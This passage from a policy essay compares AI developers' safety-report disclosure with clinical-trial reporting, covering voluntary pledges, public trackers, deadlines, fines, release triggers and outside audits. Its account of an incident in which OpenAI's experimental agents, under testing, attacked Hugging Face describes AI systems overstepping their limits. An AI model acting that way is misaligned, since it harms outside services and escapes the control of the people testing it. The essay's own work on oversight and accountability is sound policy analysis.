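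Trial sponsors also have a duty to their volunteers to publish results. *The TrialsTracker* counted 8.7 million patients in trials with no published results. AI companies usually have no equivalent group, so their duty to publish rests more on the risks their products create for customers and the public.

AI risks can arise before there is a product to report on. OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face before any duty to publish a report applied. Even an exact copy of the reporting system for drug trials would have required a report too late, because its deadlines start after the work is complete. Drug companies also normally have to show the FDA their trial data before they can sell a new drug, so someone independent may have seen the results even when the public report is missing.

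### The case for voluntary disclosure

Voluntary disclosure falls short of perfect compliance, but it compares well with reporting under the trial law. Ten of the 16 Seoul signatories (63%) published a safety framework on time with no threat of a fine, whereas sponsors reported only 41% of trials on time under a law that allowed daily fines. Google's 22-day delay was also short compared with the delays of overdue trials. However, the comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should, since publishing one policy for a well-publicised summit is easier than reporting test results for every new model.

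Companies also created many of these practices before any law required them. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, although "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of compliance cases). The law could require companies to publish and follow frameworks partly because some companies had already produced examples.

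A voluntary report can also be franker than a legal document. Wang and colleagues note that companies can experiment and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. Anthropic, for example, has published unflattering results on topics that SB 53 does not cover. If a company could be fined over any sentence in its report, its lawyers might remove the most informative ones.

Public scoring has also produced quick gains in disclosure. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, 14 provided them. They published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that the index had scored the year before published something new.

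There is good evidence that voluntary promises can start a practice of disclosure, but weaker evidence that companies keep it up. By 2025 Meta's score on the index had fallen by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Changes to the index explain only part of the decline. AI21 Labs, still one of the most open companies, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

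## Trackers, deadlines and sanctions compared for AI

Several organisations track what AI companies disclose, but most follow companies' policies rather than their reports on individual models. The Midas Project's Watchtower website logs edits to safety policies, including unannounced ones. The group also publishes analyses of apparent violations, including the Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 cases that Gallagher describes. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker rates each company that signed the Seoul pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies from A to F.

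Unlike the trial trackers, none of these sites appears to list every report owed, with the date it was due and the date it arrived. The closest match in AI is *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab. It tracks a different document, the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires for each general-purpose model. By early December 2026 the researchers had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

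The timing of these summaries suggests that companies responded more to the prospect of fines than to the duty itself. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that no meaningful summaries had appeared, even for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The Commission gained the power to fine companies the following August. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more companies had published summaries, though MiniMax was the only Chinese developer among them. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published theirs.

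The tracker may have helped, but the Commission was also writing to companies in those months, so nobody can separate the two effects. The share of missing summaries did not fall between August (20 of 59, or 34%) and December (46 of 126, or 37%). That comparison is rough because the researchers had started counting variants such as GPT-5.6 Sol as separate models in the meantime.

### What a full tracker would record

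A full tracker of safety reports would need seven fields. The table shows what those fields would have contained on 20 April 2025 for two of that year's releases.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 25 March | Mid-April |
| Kind of access | Developers and app users, including free ones | Developers |
| Duty that applies | White House and Seoul pledges | Probably none, because the model was below the industry frontier |
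| Due date | 25 March, if reports are due at release | None |
| Report date | 16 April, 22 days late | None |
| Required items missing | Results on dangerous capabilities, adversarial testing and bias | Not applicable |
| Earlier versions of the report | None yet | None |

The second field would deal with labels such as "experimental" by recording who can use a model rather than what the company calls the release. The third would protect companies from unfair accusations. GPT-4.1 would appear as exempt, with the reason given, so readers could judge whether the exemption made sense.

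The last field matters because companies often change documents without saying so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the important changes. Companies failed to identify 64% of those changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). They also replaced nine files without changing the version number.

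An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human to check it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions Zhu could compare. California requires companies to justify a material change to a framework, but the justification may not cover everything that changed, so Zhu proposes that companies also list each change. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with each revision of its main policy.

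Such a tracker would take far less work than one for clinical trials. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, or about 47 a year. The American trials tracker had more than 25,000 due trials in April 2025. One or two people could check each AI release by hand, which would avoid most of the errors that software makes when it has to infer from incomplete records whether disclosure is required.

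A tracker would not have sped things up much for a model as closely watched as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because reporters were already asking Google about the missing card. It would have been more useful for Grok 4, because someone checking xAI's website every day would probably have found the model card that reporters missed. It would also help with the hundreds of models that no journalist writes about. It could not track the reports that companies send confidentially to the EU's AI Office unless the office published the dates.

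If the tracker listed only breaches, Anthropic might look worse than a developer that had never published a policy and so had no promises to break. The list should therefore include developers that have promised nothing, with that fact in the third field.

### Why thin reports are harder to count than late ones

Anyone can work out how late a report is by subtracting its due date from its publication date. To call a report thin, someone has to decide what it should have contained, find everything the company published and judge whether each passage is good enough.

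The AI Accountability Lab ran into all of these problems, even though the EU provides a template for training summaries. The researchers found some summaries only by accident, on pages far from the model's other documentation. Google published one document for a whole family of models, so readers could not tell which data it used for which model. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did.

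The length of a safety report is a poor guide to its quality. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight safety reports and found that the stronger ones let an outsider follow the company's reasoning from a test result, through a risk threshold and the safeguards, to the decision to release. A short model card can do this if it points to the right evidence. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is brief, but a separate report explains how the company tested the model against its risk thresholds, so a tracker that covered only the card would have marked it as thin.

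Software can do some of the reading. Mamirov and colleagues had three AI models vote on whether each required topic was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" in a developer's documents, and scored 50 models for less than $3 in total, which is cheap enough to repeat with every release. However, a detailed account of a badly designed test would still get full marks.

It is easier to agree on whether an entry is blank than on how good it is. Researchers on the AI Agent Index, which documents AI systems that act on a user's behalf, found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A tracker could likewise count the required items missing from safety reports and put any grade for quality in a separate column. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by the Dublin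 researchers and a co-author from Mozilla (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), makes a similar division by scoring a summary's transparency separately from its usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Counting missing items depends on a list of required ones. The White House pledge and SB 53 both have such a list, but a company can satisfy most of either with one sentence per item. Mamirov and colleagues suggest a core of 20 to 30 fields, which developers would also publish in machine-readable form. That would do for AI roughly what standard results tables did for clinical trials.

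### Release day or a fixed number of days later

A deadline could require the report before or with the release, as SB 53 does, or allow a fixed number of days afterwards, as the trials law does. Of the 2025 reports, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's report on Deep Research each came about three weeks after release, so they would have met a 30-day deadline, and only Grok 4's card would have been late. All three companies would have missed a release-day deadline.

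A year's delay in reporting is more acceptable for clinical trials than for AI models, partly because a regulator has usually seen the evidence before a new drug reaches patients. Millions of people may use an AI model on its first day, and it may be obsolete within 18 months. Waiting does have advantages, because a company learns more once people use its model, and a team rushing to meet a launch date will make mistakes. xAI corrected several figures in its Grok 4.6 card within five days.

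A company also has much more reason to finish a report if it cannot launch the model without one. If it tested the model beforehand, as Google said it had, it already has the most important results, and publishing them on launch day should take little extra work. A company that has not finished testing would have to delay the launch or publicly admit that the tests are incomplete.

The best arrangement is probably a core report on release day, followed by a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, for supplements and corrections. The EU's code similarly allows an interim report at launch and up to 15 business days for the full one. The core report should state which version of the model the company tested and when, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, recommends. Companies often test a near-final version, and OpenAI warned in its report on o1, an earlier reasoning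 model, that the released version might perform somewhat differently.

EU law already sets a release-day deadline for one document, the training summary. It is due by the time the company places the model on the market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Even a clear deadline needs someone to enforce it, as the 46 apparently missing summaries illustrate.

### A trigger for previews, updates and internal use

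A deadline also needs an event to start from. Many of the disputes so far have been about whether a release counted, and a trigger based on what happens to the model would settle more of them than one based on its rank or label. A company could owe a report on the first day that it does any of the following:

- **Opens access.** People outside the company, other than testers under contract, can use the model. It makes no difference whether the company calls this a preview, a beta or an experiment.
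- **Improves a released model.** The company advertises better performance, or its own tests show that the model has reached a new risk threshold.
- **Uses the model widely inside the company.** Staff beyond the team that builds and tests the model can use it, or it can act without supervision on systems connected to the internet. This report could go to a regulator in confidence.

The first condition would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025. It would also have covered GPT-4.1, regardless of its rank. Companies would object to writing a full report on every minor model, so the rule could accept a page or two if an earlier report covered the risks and the company showed that the new model was no more dangerous.

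The second condition would have covered the updated Deep Think, since Google advertised its much higher score on a reasoning test. A trigger based on computing power might have missed it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its computing power threshold, according to the text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But a model can also improve by reasoning for longer before it answers, which uses no extra computing power in training.

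A company could avoid the second condition by improving a model without announcing it, but it would give up much of the commercial benefit because customers would not know the model was better.

Internal use is the hardest case. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it gives a model to many of its staff, and the third condition would make that a duty. This duty would probably not have led to a report before the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved and had meant to keep them off the internet. For accidents during testing, a duty to report the incident quickly is more useful than a duty to report on the model.

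### A hypothetical report that is 22 days late

Whether a company meets a deadline depends partly on what it gains by missing it. Suppose a delay is worth V to a company, the fine is F and the chance of a fine is p. The company can expect to pay p × F, so the fine deters the delay only if p is greater than V/F. If F is smaller than V, even a certain fine won't deter the delay.

The table compares the largest penalty a company could face under different rules if it had $10 billion in annual revenue and published a report 22 days late, as Google did. It assumes that launching without waiting for the report was worth $2 million to the company, less than a tenth of one day's revenue.

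| Rule | Largest fine for 22 days | Chance of that fine needed to deter the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | $0 | No chance is high enough |
| $11,569 a day from the due date | 22 × $11,569 = $254,518 | No chance is high enough |
| California's cap, for one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act | $22 million | More than 9.1% |
| EU maximum of 3% of turnover | $300 million | More than 0.67% |

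The daily rate of $11,569 comes from the Bennett Institute's American trials tracker, which has used the same figure since its launch. The table makes that rule look stronger than it is, because under the FDA's 30-day notice period a company that was 22 days late would owe no daily fine.

The results depend on how much the delay is worth to the company. If it were worth $200,000, California's maximum fine would deter it when the chance of being fined is above 20%, and the daily fine would deter it when the chance is above 79%. A company may also care about its reputation, in which case a smaller fine would be enough. But the fines that Congress designed for clinical-trial sponsors are too small to deter large developers, even if the government imposed one every time.

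A capped fine stays the same however late the report is, whereas a daily fine, if large enough, gives the company a reason to publish sooner. The proposed FRONTIER Act would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

The EU's maximum fine looks large enough to deter companies even if the Commission rarely imposes it, but the Commission would hardly impose it for a three-week delay. If the likely fine were 1% of the maximum, or $3 million, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 67% to deter the delay. The Commission may also be slow. Draft EU rules set a five-year time limit for fines, which investigators could restart up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That makes it harder for a company to escape a fine by stalling, but the model might be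 out of use long before the company paid.

Raising the chance of a fine is therefore as important as raising its size. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general, as well as the federal one, enforce the penalty, so one reluctant agency could not leave the fines unused, as the FDA did. A published scale of fines would also help. If a missing report cost a large developer $500,000 a day from the day after launch, the regulator would need only two dates to calculate the fine, and the company could calculate it before deciding to launch.

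### Warnings, contracts and market access

An automatic warning costs almost nothing, so a regulator can send one whenever a report appears overdue. With only a few dozen releases a year, it could check by hand that the report was really due and write to the company the next morning. The FDA's pre-notices suggest that a specific letter to a named recipient can work well, at least when the sender has the power to fine.

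Warnings are also useful when a report lacks detail, because a regulator can ask a question instead of making an accusation. The Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, but a regulator could ask. The Commission has begun to use its powers this way. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. In the same month, several advocacy groups urged European leaders to follow such requests with "the full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market.

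Withholding a contract or blocking a launch is a stronger threat, because the company loses the benefit until it publishes. The government doesn't have to prove a violation in court, and the chance of a penalty is close to 100% if officials apply the rule every time. If the hypothetical company expected a tenth of its revenue from the new model, each day without a launch would cost it about $2.7 million, more than it gained from the whole delay in publishing.

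OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the blueprint's procurement requirement and audits rely on test methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. This is a good objection to requiring that a model be safe, but a much weaker one to requiring that a report exist, since a purchasing officer can check that in minutes. A report requirement could have put pressure on Google and xAI in 2025, though only if the sales at stake were large enough to matter to them.

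The think tank also noted that under OpenAI's plan, a federal body would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a company could launch anyway if the evaluation ran late. Days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they do not submit information about their models, according to MeriTalk. The bill would also ban those developers from deploying a model until they comply, according to the text on congress.wiki.

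A ban is so severe that officials may hesitate to use it over paperwork, just as NIH hesitated to cut off whole universities. It would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and a company might respond by staying out of a smaller market. GovAI found that AI companies have sometimes delayed or skipped releases in the EU and UK. A rule that keeps a new model off the market until its report appears is more credible than one that withdraws a model people already depend on.

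### Objections to enforcement

Companies may write less if a court can punish them for what they write, and there is some evidence that this has happened. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that was much thinner than its voluntary policy, according to Gallagher. The document defined risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's looser framework followed in May.

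Attaching consequences to test results can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its promise to pause created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure, but another company might.

These are strong reasons not to fine a company for reporting bad news, and good reasons to protect honest mistakes. They are a weak case against fines for late reporting, which don't depend on the report's contents. A law could also accept "we did not test this" as a valid answer to any required item, so that readers would learn about the gap and the company would have no need to hide it behind vague wording.

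Another worry is that a detailed report could help attackers. Some details could, such as the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a toxin, but scores are much less useful to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on hacking challenges, for example, gave defenders warning without showing anyone how to hack. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that developers explain what they have withheld and why, and suggests ways to prove that withheld material exists. For instance, a company can publish a hash of its test plan, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if the file were changed. An auditor could then confirm that the company had not rewritten the plan after seeing the results.

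Enforcement could also burden small developers, who have fewer staff and lawyers. A fixed daily fine is unfair to them because a sum that is trivial for a large company could ruin a start-up. Fines based on turnover adjust for size, but the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million applies even to small companies, so one with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe three quarters of it. The simplest protection is to exempt small developers from most duties, as SB 53 does.

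But small size does not seem to prevent good disclosure. In the AI Accountability Lab's grades for training summaries, the small French developer Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative were near the top, with marks from B+ to A+, while Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly received Cs and Ds. These small developers may have had less to hide about their data, and a data summary is much cheaper to produce than tests for dangerous capabilities.

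Rules can also become outdated as the technology changes. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing how companies should manage risk, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards.

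That argument applies far more to a report's contents than to its deadline. Nobody knows which tests will matter in 2030, but customers will still want the results before they use a model. Legislators could therefore set the deadline and the penalty in law and let an agency revise the list of required items every year. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would have let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards by regulation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

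Agencies can also be slow to set rules. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A law should therefore include a basic list of reportable incidents that applies until the agency produces a better one.

### Outside audits of what reports contain

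Trackers, deadlines and fines can make a company publish on time, but they don't show whether the report is accurate. Someone independent has to check the evidence behind it. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted material. According to Roll Call, the checks would take place twice a year and the results would go to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Illinois legislators also passed a bill in 2026 that introduces third-party audits, according to CIO Dive.

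An auditor would be most useful for questions that outsiders cannot settle from the published text:

- whether the company tested the version it released, and on what date;
- whether it ran other tests and left out the results;
- whether the scores in the report match the original records;
- whether it followed its own framework when it decided to release the model.

An answer to the first question would have shown whether Google finished its dangerous-capability tests before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second question concerns the AI equivalent of the unpublished trial. A company that runs the same test five times and reports only the safest result can mislead readers without stating anything false, and only someone with access to the logs would know.

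Industry groups object that audits could expose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice made this argument in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that going without audits was riskier. The concern is reasonable, but financial auditors routinely handle confidential information under professional duties of secrecy. The public needs only the auditor's findings, so the underlying files can stay confidential.

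A more serious problem is that an audit can be no better than the standard it applies. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance document because the company wrote the document to be easy to satisfy. Third-party certification in the chemical industry's programme may have had the same limitation. Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting, in which an independent board, rather than the companies being audited, writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

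A company that can choose, pay and replace its auditor, as the White House accord seems to allow, has some influence over how hard that auditor looks. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning auditors from a licensed pool and collecting the fee itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry, since there are only about five leading laboratories to examine. The team would need staff who understand the models as well as the companies do, but the companies can usually pay them more.
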